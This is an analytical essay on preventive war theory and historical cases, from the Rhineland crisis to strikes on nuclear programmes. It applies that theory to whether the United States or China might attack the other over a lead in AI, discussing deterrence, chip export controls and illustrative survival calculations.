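Germany's move into the Rhineland in 1936 was the last good opportunity to stop it. The Versailles treaty had kept German forces out of the region so that France could invade easily if Germany broke the treaty. Hitler sent in a small force, and few of its soldiers went west of the Rhine. But French military intelligence counted police and party formations as troops, and the army told ministers that it could not act without an expensive mobilisation. France was weeks from an election, and its currency was in trouble. British ministers would not support force, and much of the British public thought the Germans were only entering their own territory.

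Norrin Ripsman, a political scientist, and Levy examined these decisions in a 2007 article on the preventive war that never happened. They found that French leaders took the German threat seriously but would not fight without Britain, which was unwilling to join them. France thought it might need British help if a limited operation turned into a long war. If it attacked alone, it also risked losing Britain as an ally in any later war. France had the stronger motive for preventive war, but it in effect left the decision to Britain.

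In a second article, *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war for good. By the time of the Rhineland crisis, British leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour, but that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. On this account, appeasement was a way to delay the war until Britain's odds improved.

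If this is right, British leaders in 1936 thought they were behind but about to catch up, rather than in permanent decline, so they had the same reason to wait as any rising state. Hitler made much the same forecast in November 1937. He expected other countries' rearmament to overtake his own, so he wanted to fight early. The logic that Levy and Copeland describe explains both why Britain waited in the later 1930s and why Germany hurried.

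Britain's expectation of a recovery explains its behaviour after 1936 better than its inaction in 1933–35, when Germany was still weak. In those years British leaders were less certain of Hitler's aims, and an attack would have looked like aggression against a country demanding only equal treatment. Memories of the First World War, in which about 1.4 million French soldiers died, made another war hard to contemplate. The risk of fighting Germany was much greater by the time its intentions were clear enough to justify taking that risk.

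Britain also probably had more than one purpose. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, seems to have hoped that Munich would bring a lasting settlement as well as time to rearm. He may have wanted a strong air force to deter Hitler rather than to fight him later. Scholars, including Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) in *Correspondence*, still argue about these motives. Ministers could have held both hopes, since rearmament would be useful whether or not appeasement succeeded.

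Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, uses a game-theoretic model to study how rising states behave as power shifts toward them. A rising state that fears a preventive attack has reason to reassure its rival. If an attack would hurt the declining state more than the coming shift in power would, the rising state is safe and may use threats to demand more. Fuerst argues that Germany did this to France, exploiting its unwillingness to act, first in the Rhineland and then over the Sudetenland. After 1949, by contrast, West Germany feared preventive action and so tried to reassure France.

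The model suggests that French caution encouraged Hitler to take greater risks. It explains the caution itself less well, because the shift in power turned out to be enormous, and France lost its independence little more than four years after the Rhineland crisis. French leaders could have judged that a war was not worth fighting in 1936 only if they underestimated how far Germany would go or thought they could still stop it later.

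Delay also had disadvantages for Britain that its forecast did not fully include. In 1937 Hitler expected that taking Austria and Czechoslovakia would give Germany shorter borders, enough men for about twelve new divisions and, if three million inhabitants were expelled, food for five to six million people. In September 1938 some German officers planned to arrest him if Britain threatened war, but the Munich agreement removed their opportunity. The agreement also gave Germany the Czech border fortifications that had worried Blomberg. Britain used the delay to build radar stations and modern fighters, which helped it survive in 1940, but Germany also gained Czech tanks that it used to invade France.

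## Declining powers that did not go to war

In 1933, France had a much stronger army than Germany and good reason to expect to lose this advantage, yet it did not attack. Copeland's evidence includes few cases like this, because he mostly studied periods in which a major war broke out or came close.

### Copeland's thirteen cases

Copeland tested his theory on thirteen major wars and crises. Three are early contests between two great powers, such as Rome and Carthage. Six are multipolar wars between 1600 and 1945: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. The rest come from the Cold War. He concludes that in all thirteen cases a state that feared decline started the conflict, and that in five of the six multipolar wars this state was markedly stronger than any other. He treats the Seven Years' War as an anomaly because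 Prussia, which attacked first in 1756, was one of the smaller great powers.

The finding about superiority is better evidence than the finding about fear. Most governments fear decline relative to some rival, so a historian who looks for that fear will usually find it. If nine in ten great powers had this fear at any given time, there would be about a one in four chance that the states that started thirteen wars all had it. But only one state can be the strongest. With five great powers equally likely to start each war, the chance that the strongest would start at least five out of six is only about 1 in 600. However, Copeland himself judged which states were markedly superior, and a strong state may attack out of ambition as well as fear.

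Neither finding shows how often decline leads to war. Suppose great powers' fear of decline led to a war or crisis 13 times. That would be 65 per cent of cases if they feared decline on 20 occasions, which would make decline very dangerous, but less than 7 per cent if they feared it on 200. Copeland's list would look the same either way, because it leaves out the occasions when no war or crisis followed. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) criticises Copeland, Gilpin and Schweller for choosing cases by their outcome. A better test is to start with shifts in power and then look at what followed.

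### Statistical tests of the preventive motive

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), Lemke looked for the motive in the large set of dyad-years that Henripin criticised. He found that it was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Levy objects that such studies rely on a single index of power. He recommends measuring military, economic and demographic strength separately, because different states fear different kinds of decline.

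Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, but most datasets measure only the power it had at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This is the best statistical support for the preventive motive, and it suggests that Lemke's result may depend on how he measured power. But the model's forecasts may differ from what leaders expected at the time. Many of Bismarck's contemporaries, who had no such model, predicted future power badly.

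An effect like this can also be real without making war likely. If the chance of war between two states is normally one in a thousand each year, and an expected shift doubles it, the chance of peace in any given year is still 998 in a thousand. Researchers have to follow declining great powers individually to learn what they usually do.

### How declining great powers usually respond

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, compared eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. They counted a decline when a great power lost a place in the ranking by share of world output for at least five years. They asked whether the state retrenched, that is, cut its commitments to match its reduced means. A retrenching state might leave more of the defence burden to its allies, spend less on its army or stay out of disputes.

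*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, an *International Security* policy brief, reports that eleven to fifteen of the eighteen declining powers retrenched. Only one to four of the cases involved a war close to the time when one power overtook another. Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years, they cut their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. These results contradict Gilpin's claim that states which saw a choice between decline and war have usually fought.

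MacDonald and Parent also found that states retrenched more when they declined faster, whereas Levy expects a fast decline to strengthen the motive for war. Both can be right, because MacDonald and Parent measured declines that had already happened, while Levy writes about declines that leaders expect. A state that has just fallen behind has lost part of the advantage that made an early war attractive. Copeland, too, expects a multipolar power to attack before its rival catches up, so a study of wars around the moment of overtaking could miss these earlier ones.

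MacDonald and Parent's data leave out Germany in 1914, the case that best supports Copeland. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of their later book, points out that their measure does not register Germany's fear of Russia. The German economy had not lost its rank in 1914, but Bethmann was worried about how large the Russian army would be in 1917. The book's revised list has sixteen declines, none of them American or Chinese, although Americans have repeatedly believed that their country was in decline.

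Zelikow would rather list the periods in which governments seriously debated their own decline, including any in which they considered preventive war. He expects the list would still include many successful retrenchments. This seems likely, but nobody can say what share of these declines led to war until someone compiles the list.

The evidence that retrenchment works is weaker than the evidence that it is common. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched later regained their rank, while none of the other three did. But if every state had a 40 per cent chance of recovery, whether or not it retrenched, all three would still fail to recover about a fifth of the time.

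Retrenchment can also create new dangers when it succeeds. After its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, Russia responded to its decline peacefully. It gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy. By 1912, as Zelikow describes, the recovery had astonished Europe. It also gave Germany a motive for war. Russia then began the arms programme that alarmed Germany, and Russian ministers became less willing to back down in the Balkans.

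### Lee's twelve power shifts

Lee, a political scientist at Korea University, selected pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the balance of total output shifted by at least 20 per cent over about a decade. He kept only pairs in which the declining state's military planners considered the rising state their main enemy in some region. This left twelve cases.

| What happened | Cases, with the declining state first | Did Lee judge the declining state markedly superior in military power? |
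|---|---|---|
| Declining state attacked | France and Germany (1870), Germany and Russia (1914), Germany and the Soviet Union (1941) | Yes |
| Declining state attacked | Japan and Russia (1904), Austria and Russia (1914), Japan and the United States (1941) | No |
| Rising state attacked | France and Germany (1914 and 1939), Britain and Germany (1914 and 1939) | No |
| Peace | Russia and Germany (1870–90) | Yes |
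| Peace | Britain and the United States (1860–1914) | No |

Ten of the twelve shifts ended in war, a far higher share than MacDonald and Parent found. Much of the difference arises because Lee chose states that already regarded each other as their main enemy, and such states are more likely to fight than states chosen only because one of them fell in an economic ranking. This fits Levy's view that decline is most dangerous when leaders expect a hostile rival. Lee also counts the First World War four times, once for each pair of enemies, and the ten cases come from only about five separate wars.

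Lee credits Copeland's theory with four correct predictions out of twelve, and power transition theory with two. The score understates Copeland's success. All four attacks by a rising state are German attacks on France or Britain in the two world wars, and Lee also counts Germany as declining relative to Russia or the Soviet Union in both wars. Copeland argues that Germany attacked in the west because it feared Russia and, later, the Soviet Union. If he is right, these cases and Austria's war with Russia support his theory. His argument is strong for 1914 but weaker for 1939, because Hitler had other reasons to fight.

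Japan's two wars and Russia's restraint toward Germany after 1870 remain difficult cases for Copeland. Japan attacked without marked superiority in 1904 and 1941. The war of 1904 involved only two great powers, so it was not a major war in Copeland's sense. Russia had the stronger army when Germany began to outgrow it, but did not attack in the next twenty years. Copeland could answer that Russia had far more people and land than Germany, so its leaders could expect to recover.

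Some of Lee's judgments are debatable too. He lists France as the markedly superior state that attacked in 1870, but within seven weeks Prussia and its German allies had captured one of the two main French armies and surrounded the other. Lebow treats Prussia as the initiator because Bismarck provoked France into declaring war.

Lee's own theory is that a declining state attacks if it has a plan for a quick victory. He distinguishes a *manoeuvre strategy*, which aims to paralyse the enemy by striking at a weak point, from an *attrition strategy*, which wears the enemy down in a series of battles. He gives three reasons why a manoeuvre strategy makes preventive war more likely:

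- It promises a short and cheap war.
- It will stop working once the rising state has enough troops to cover its weak points, so the declining state loses its plan as well as its relative strength.
- It depends on surprise, so the declining state cannot reveal it in negotiations. The rising state underestimates the danger and offers too little to prevent war.

The third reason gives a concrete source for the private information that Fearon describes. Japan could not have used its plan to attack Port Arthur as a bargaining threat without warning the Russians.

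All five declining states that had a manoeuvre strategy attacked. Only two of the seven shifts in which the declining state had an attrition strategy passed without war. The theory explains seven cases in all. Critics can object that leaders who want a war will order a plan for winning it quickly. Lee answers that armies always prefer a quick victory but often lack the intelligence and skill to plan one. Even so, Germany had the Schlieffen Plan for years before 1914 and stayed at peace in several crises, so the plan alone cannot explain when Germany attacked.

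Lee's *Power Shifts, Strategy and War* extends the argument to fourteen power shifts over two centuries and devotes a chapter to Russia's peaceful response to German growth. Russia plausibly held back because it had no plan for a quick victory. This explanation, unlike Copeland's, doesn't require Russian leaders to have been confident about the distant future.

### Standing and Copeland's reply

Lebow thinks all these researchers overestimate the role of power. He recorded 107 motives for 94 wars that involved great or rising powers after 1648. He classed 62 as standing, meaning a state's rank in the eyes of others, and only 19 as security. He also found that dominant powers started 21 wars, none against a rising power.

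The last result is less relevant to preventive war than it seems. For Lebow, a "rising power" is a state still seeking recognition as a great power. Russia had that recognition by 1721, so he does not count it as rising in 1914. He also does not count Germany as dominant. Germany's fear of Russian growth could therefore have caused the First World War without affecting his result.

Lebow's figures for motives are a more serious challenge, although they depend on how he classified disputed wars. He gave standing and security equal weight as motives for the war of 1914, even though he considers standing more important, and he put Hitler's wars in a residual category. The two motives also overlap. A great power that expects to become weaker may fear both an attack and a loss of rank, and either fear gives it a reason to act early. Lebow's list includes only wars, so, like Copeland's, it can't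 show how often states that wanted higher standing gained it or gave it up peacefully.

Copeland's main reply to all the peaceful cases is that he never expected decline alone to cause major war. In a multipolar system, the declining state must also be markedly superior in military power, and its leaders must believe the decline is deep and inevitable. Few of MacDonald and Parent's eighteen states were the strongest military power of their time, so Copeland's theory would have predicted peace for most of them.

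This reply is fair, but it greatly reduces the number of cases that can test the theory. The Soviet Union in the early 1980s is one of the few peaceful cases that seem to meet Copeland's conditions. The system was bipolar, Soviet nuclear forces roughly matched American ones, and the Soviet economy was stagnating and much smaller than the American one. Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind in technology, but they cut their commitments and negotiated instead of attacking. Copeland can explain this by the certainty of nuclear retaliation, which made war a worse choice than almost any decline, and in later work he emphasises Soviet hopes of trade with the West. Both explanations are reasonable, but retaliation would have deterred Soviet leaders whatever they thought about their long-term prospects.

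### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after the Second World War. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end, but experts disagreed about when. Some scientists expected a Soviet bomb within three to five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might take twenty. The CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date in July 1949, the month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

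A few prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both argued for forcing a confrontation with Stalin before he had the bomb. Groves wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the atomic facilities of any country that was not a firm ally. Air force officers wanted to destroy enemy bombers before they took off because, they argued, no defence could stop every bomber. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes one general's advice: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." If the general meant to strike only when an attack was imminent, however, he was advocating preemption rather than preventive war.

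Copeland argues that the United States behaved as his theory predicts. It feared the growth of Soviet power and adopted a harder policy in 1945, accepting some risk of provoking Stalin. It did not need a preventive war because it was losing only one advantage, its atomic monopoly. Its economy was about three times the size of the Soviet Union's, a reserve with no comparable equivalent in Germany in 1914, so it could expect to stay ahead in an arms race.

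This explanation is persuasive about the economy but less clear about potential power. Copeland cites Russia's larger population and territory to show that it threatened Germany in 1914. But in 1945 the Soviet Union also had about a fifth more people than the United States and more than twice as much land. He can answer that the population gap was small in this case and the American lead in technology large, but he then has to say how much weight each part of potential power should have, and different weights could lead to different predictions.

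The United States also had too few atomic bombs to be confident of winning. It had nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948, and for most of this period only about thirty bombers could carry them. A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union.

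Western Europe would probably have suffered most from such a war. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Germany and eastern Europe. NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper that appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*, records the Joint Chiefs' view that the Soviet Union was ready to overrun most of Western Europe immediately if a major war began. Bombing Soviet cities could have started the war that American policy was trying to prevent and left the United States without the allies it wanted to protect.

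Moral objections also mattered. Truman publicly condemned preventive war and dismissed Anderson for advocating it, and NSC-68 warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Still, Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities, so he did not reject every use of the weapon. Most Americans apparently distinguished between bombing an enemy in wartime and starting a war.

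George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containment, gave another reason to wait. He thought Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler and would avoid a major war if the West stood firm. By Levy's reasoning, this view weakened the motive for attacking even a Soviet Union that was sure to become stronger, because it made a later war seem less likely.

All these considerations favoured peace between 1945 and 1949, so historians cannot use those years alone to decide which one mattered most. The next few years provide a little more evidence. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way missions. According to Zelikow, American officials considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954 but never chose it. The shortage of bombs therefore cannot explain American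 restraint throughout the period. The danger to Europe, the moral objection and the strength of the American economy all remained.

The danger to Europe is probably the most important of these. If the Soviet economy had been larger than the American one and growing quickly, Copeland would have expected American leaders to consider war much more seriously, but they would still have had to accept the likely loss of Western Europe. His explanation helps explain why they felt able to live with a Soviet bomb, while the likely losses in a war explain why even those who feared a future with that bomb had no good plan for preventing it.

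### Strikes on nuclear programmes

States have used force several times to stop weaker rivals from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy considers the acquisition of these weapons the clearest example of a military threshold that can provoke an attack when a rival is about to cross it.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. It then expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria. The Syrian government denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, so Syria could avoid retaliating without being openly humiliated.

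The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and Iran fired several hundred missiles at Israeli territory. On 22 June the United States bombed three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. A ceasefire followed two days later, after about a thousand people had died in Iran and about thirty in Israel. American officials' estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years, and inspectors could not confirm what had happened to its most highly enriched uranium. These uncertainties left Levy's question of how soon the target can rebuild as hard to answer as it was before the attack.

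Governments have also considered such strikes and decided against them.

| Target | What the threatened state did | How the target could have responded |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | By invading Western Europe |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered a strike and rejected it | By fighting American allies and forces in Asia |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered a strike and did not carry it out | By fighting a long land war, possibly with a few nuclear weapons |
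| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Weakly, because it was fighting Iran |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered a strike but negotiated | By shelling Seoul |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | With missiles, at great risk to itself |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed several sites | With missiles, after Israel had weakened its allies and air defences |

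The table is incomplete, but it suggests that fear of a new weapon leads states to use force mainly when the target cannot do much damage in return. This supports Levy's view that the harm a state expects from fighting matters as much as the decline it expects. The Soviet, Chinese and North Korean programmes all produced weapons without suffering such an attack, so studying only the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran could give the false impression that states usually attack a rival's nuclear programme.

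Successful raids on Iraq and Syria are therefore weak evidence of whether one great power would start a major war against another. The two Chinese cases are more relevant. In 1963 American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's nuclear programme, and in 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the United States about how it would react to a Soviet strike. China was far weaker than either country at the time, but neither attacked.

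## Whether the state that leads in AI would strike first

### Which state is declining

In 1963, when the United States considered a strike on China's nuclear programme, everyone could see which country was ahead and which was catching up. That is harder to tell in an AI race. If the United States leads China in AI but expects China to catch up, the United States is the declining state and has the preventive motive. If China expects the American lead to grow, China has the motive instead. The two governments' forecasts could also conflict, with American officials fearing that China will soon catch up and Chinese officials fearing that it never will. Both would then have a reason to act early, as Levy thinks France and Prussia did before 1870.

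AI systems already help program their successors, so the leading state's AI may improve faster than its rivals' AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives this compounding effect as one reason the United States might acquire powerful AI well before other countries. In the extreme case, called an *intelligence explosion*, AI would advance quickly from AGI, which matches humans at most cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly all of them. A state that expects its lead to grow in this way is a rising state, and by Copeland's reasoning it should keep the peace and wait.

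But rivals can also hire the leading state's engineers, steal its code, or train their own models on the answers its models give (distillation). A state that expects to lose its lead in these ways resembles Gilpin's declining leader.

A state's lead in AI can shrink in months while its advantage in ability grows. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and its systems improve by one unit a month, so they are eight units better. If its lead falls to six months but progress becomes twice as fast, its systems are twelve units better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Either government could therefore misjudge which of them is declining.

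### The United States and China in 2026

Copeland's theory is about the strongest military power, which need not be the leader in AI. At present the United States is both. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China trails in advanced chips and AI models but not in electricity generation or in how fast it can build data centres. China also controls materials that American industry needs. RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily* estimates China's share at about 85 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and 90 per cent of its rare-earth permanent magnets.

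| Measure | Which country is ahead | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| Military power | The United States in nuclear forces and quality; China is roughly its equal in numbers of surface ships, conventional missiles and drones | Worldwide forces, not what each could bring to a war over Taiwan |
| Total output | The United States at market exchange rates; China after adjusting for its lower prices | The whole economy |
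| Manufacturing | China, with more than a quarter of the world total against about a sixth | All goods, including many that have no military use |
| Electricity | China, which generates more than twice as much | All uses, of which data centres are a small part |
| Population | China, with about 1.4 billion people against 340 million | People, not skilled engineers |
| Computing power for AI | The United States, by perhaps eleven to one | A company's forecast, which assumes tighter American export controls |
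| AI models | The United States, by four to seven months | Two Chinese models, on cyber tasks only |

The last two figures are the most relevant to an AI race and the easiest to misuse. The eleven-to-one forecast that Ferguson quotes comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It competes with Chinese developers and was arguing for stricter controls. The gap of four to seven months comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in July 2026. That estimate does not cover models that Chinese developers keep to themselves, or skills such as scientific research and weapons design.

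The United States has some features of Copeland's declining dominant state. Its armed forces are stronger than China's, but China has four times as many people and a larger industrial base. Copeland also believes that China's rise has further to go, according to the Independent Institute's review of his 2024 book.

However, AI could change what counts as potential power. Germany in 1914 could do nothing about Russia's larger population, but a country with very capable AI could run millions of copies to do work that now requires people. An American lead in AI might therefore make up for a smaller population. Washington would then have less reason to fear decline while it leads, but more reason to fear losing the lead. Copeland wrote his theory long before this was a practical concern, so it does not settle how much AI should count relative to factories and people.

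### Being overtaken, and what it would cost

Applied to AI, Copeland's theory implies that the United States would be likely to attack China only if American leaders believed that China was going to overtake them, that their decline would be deep and hard to reverse, that milder measures would fail, and that a strike would succeed without unacceptable harm to the United States.

The evidence for the first belief is mixed. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and Ferguson reports the company's estimate that others would match it within six to eighteen months. But a rival that matches Mythos will still be behind if the leader has built a better model by then. Ferguson expects the United States to reach AGI and superintelligence before China.

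The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* distinguishes a world where transformative AI arrives within two or three years from one where it takes a decade or more. A slower pace would give China time to build its own chip industry. If the decisive advances come soon, the United States will probably make them first, so it has little reason to fear being overtaken. If they take a decade, it has more to fear but also has years to build power stations, train engineers and protect its secrets. Neither case looks much like Germany's in 1914, when its leaders thought they had about three years before being overtaken and no good remedy.

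How much losing the lead would matter depends on whether AI could give a state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Patell and Guest's stricter definition requires that the state can get the outcomes it prefers by every instrument of power and can stay in that position indefinitely. If China could gain such an advantage, losing the lead would be an extremely deep decline. If AI cannot provide one, the leader would lose wealth and some military quality but keep the nuclear weapons that protect it from invasion.

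If leaders believe that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, they will value the lead more as well as fear losing it. A state that already had such an advantage could use it to stay ahead, so it would no longer be declining. The preventive motive should therefore be strongest earlier, when leaders expect AI to become decisive but think a rival will gain the advantage first. They would not yet have superintelligence to help them win, so they would have to attack a nuclear power with their existing forces.

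### Whether a strike would work

Bostrom argued that a group with a decisive strategic advantage could suppress its competitors and make itself the world's only top-level authority. He acknowledged that human leaders might hold back, as American leaders did when only the United States had atomic weapons, partly because people dislike staking everything on a gamble.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in superintelligence of a year or two, or even months, could be militarily decisive. The leader might defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding enemy submarines and mobile launchers and building far better missile defences. But he wanted the United States to use its lead to offer China a deal once China could see it would lose the race. Neither writer predicts an American surprise attack.

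Fearon, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that such a strike could ever be safe to try. An attacker would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. The operation would involve thousands of steps and could never be rehearsed under real conditions. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide nuclear weapons in the oceans or even inside the attacker's own country. Even near-perfect missile defence would not make a strike safe, because a state can deliver a bomb by ship or smuggle it in.

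A simple calculation, not taken from Fearon, supports his argument. Suppose the target has 60 hidden launchers, any one of which could destroy a city, and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 30 per cent chance of destroying all 60. To raise that to 94 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher.

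Rendall and colleagues reply that people cannot judge what a superintelligence could do, any more than gorillas can work out how humans might defeat them. They also point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their argument gives states fair reason to worry about a rival's superintelligence, but it does little to justify launching a strike. A leader who attacks a nuclear power needs confidence that the plan will work, and uncertainty about what AI can do makes that confidence harder to justify.

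Fearon's argument is weaker on timing, because countermeasures take years to build and an AI advance might make an existing nuclear force vulnerable before its owner could respond. China is more exposed than Russia because its force is much smaller. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a while, but he thinks a planned attack is unlikely even then. He thinks it more likely that two states in a crisis would each fear the other was about to strike, which could lead one of them to preempt.

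American leaders could also order a much smaller attack, on Chinese data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, especially if they could see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

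Levy's question about how soon the target could rebuild applies here too. Bombs would destroy buildings and chips, but not copies of the models stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Strikes on Chinese territory would not affect that capacity, although Washington could try to cut it off by other means. But export controls would make the destroyed chips hard to replace, so the delay could be longer than after an attack on a country that could buy more.

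### Chip controls as the milder measure

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), officials said they wanted to deny China the chips behind its military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. In Copeland's scheme this is containment, which a declining leader should try before considering war.

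The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In July 2025 it reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. GZERO Media's *China's 'trump' card, tariff brinkmanship, Epstein fallout, and more* describes this as a concession that President Trump made to regain access to Chinese minerals. In December 2025 he agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed, including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

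By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to firms with links to China, according to a congressional report covered by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh in *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). The department had received requests for more than 3.4 million.

On 16 November 2026, it moved to close the gap left by remote access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips for any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some American companies. The rule came in the week of Trump's planned visit to China,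 and his administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Four days later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips.

The United States has licensed the export of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to its main rival, which it would hardly have done if it believed its survival depended on its lead in AI. Lobbying by Nvidia and the need for rare earths help explain the decision, but officials who expected a deep and permanent decline would probably have resisted both pressures. The United States could also still tighten its export controls a great deal, so it cannot yet conclude that measures short of war have failed.

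Analysts disagree about how well the chip export controls work. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) argues that they slow China's chip industry in important ways without killing it, preserving the American lead. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies, and the article finds that the present controls have similar gaps. Steinfeld (2025) warns that they also hinder American chip designers and may have unwanted effects on Chinese industry. These findings are compatible, because controls with gaps can still delay China. A two-year delay would be very valuable if the decisive advances came within those two years, but much less so if they took fifteen.

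Copeland's survival calculation shows how much depends on these judgments. The table below applies his method to AI with invented numbers. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a war with a nuclear-armed rival, which is probably generous. Controls carry a 5 per cent risk of inadvertent war. They halve the leader's chance of being overtaken, except in the last row, where they reduce it only from 90 to 85 per cent.

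| Chance of being overtaken without controls | Chance that the rival then attacks | Chance of defeat if it does | Survival if the leader does nothing | With controls | With war now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 50% | 90% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90%, and controls barely help | 80% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

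In the first row, nuclear deterrence still works after the rival takes the lead, as Fearon expects. In the other rows, AI has largely defeated deterrence, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible. War is the best choice only in the last row, where the leader is almost sure it will be overtaken, expects to be attacked and would probably lose, and thinks controls are nearly useless.

The leader's view of AI also affects how provocative its controls can sensibly be. The controls are worth having only if the risk of inadvertent war stays below about 6 per cent in the first row, or 37 per cent in the second.

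### How the controls look from China

Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests that export controls can themselves raise the risk of war. If the United States restricted sales to China in order to slow its own decline, China could come to expect decline too.

In August 2022, Copeland (2022) applied the theory to chips in *When Trade Leads to War*. He wrote that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips and needed them to catch up with the United States. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off the supply, they might seize Taiwan to avoid long-term economic decline, much as Japan went to war after the American oil embargo of 1941. He advised Washington to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines that make them.

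Six weeks later the United States restricted both. The controls covered Nvidia's best AI chips, which a Taiwanese company manufactures, so Washington did part of what Copeland had warned against. More than four years later, China has not attacked Taiwan. This counts against a simple version of his argument, but the controls were much narrower than the embargo on Japan, and China could still buy ordinary chips, rent computers abroad and develop its own industry. Copeland also saw reasons for China to be cautious, since an invasion could destroy the chip factories and would bring sanctions that China, which depends on trade, could not easily bear.

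Beijing has not acted as if it were desperate for American chips. It has limited imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and Financial Express reports that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Japan would not have restricted oil imports this way in 1941, because its navy faced running out of fuel within about two years. A shortage of the best chips slows a country's progress but does not stop its ships and aircraft from operating.

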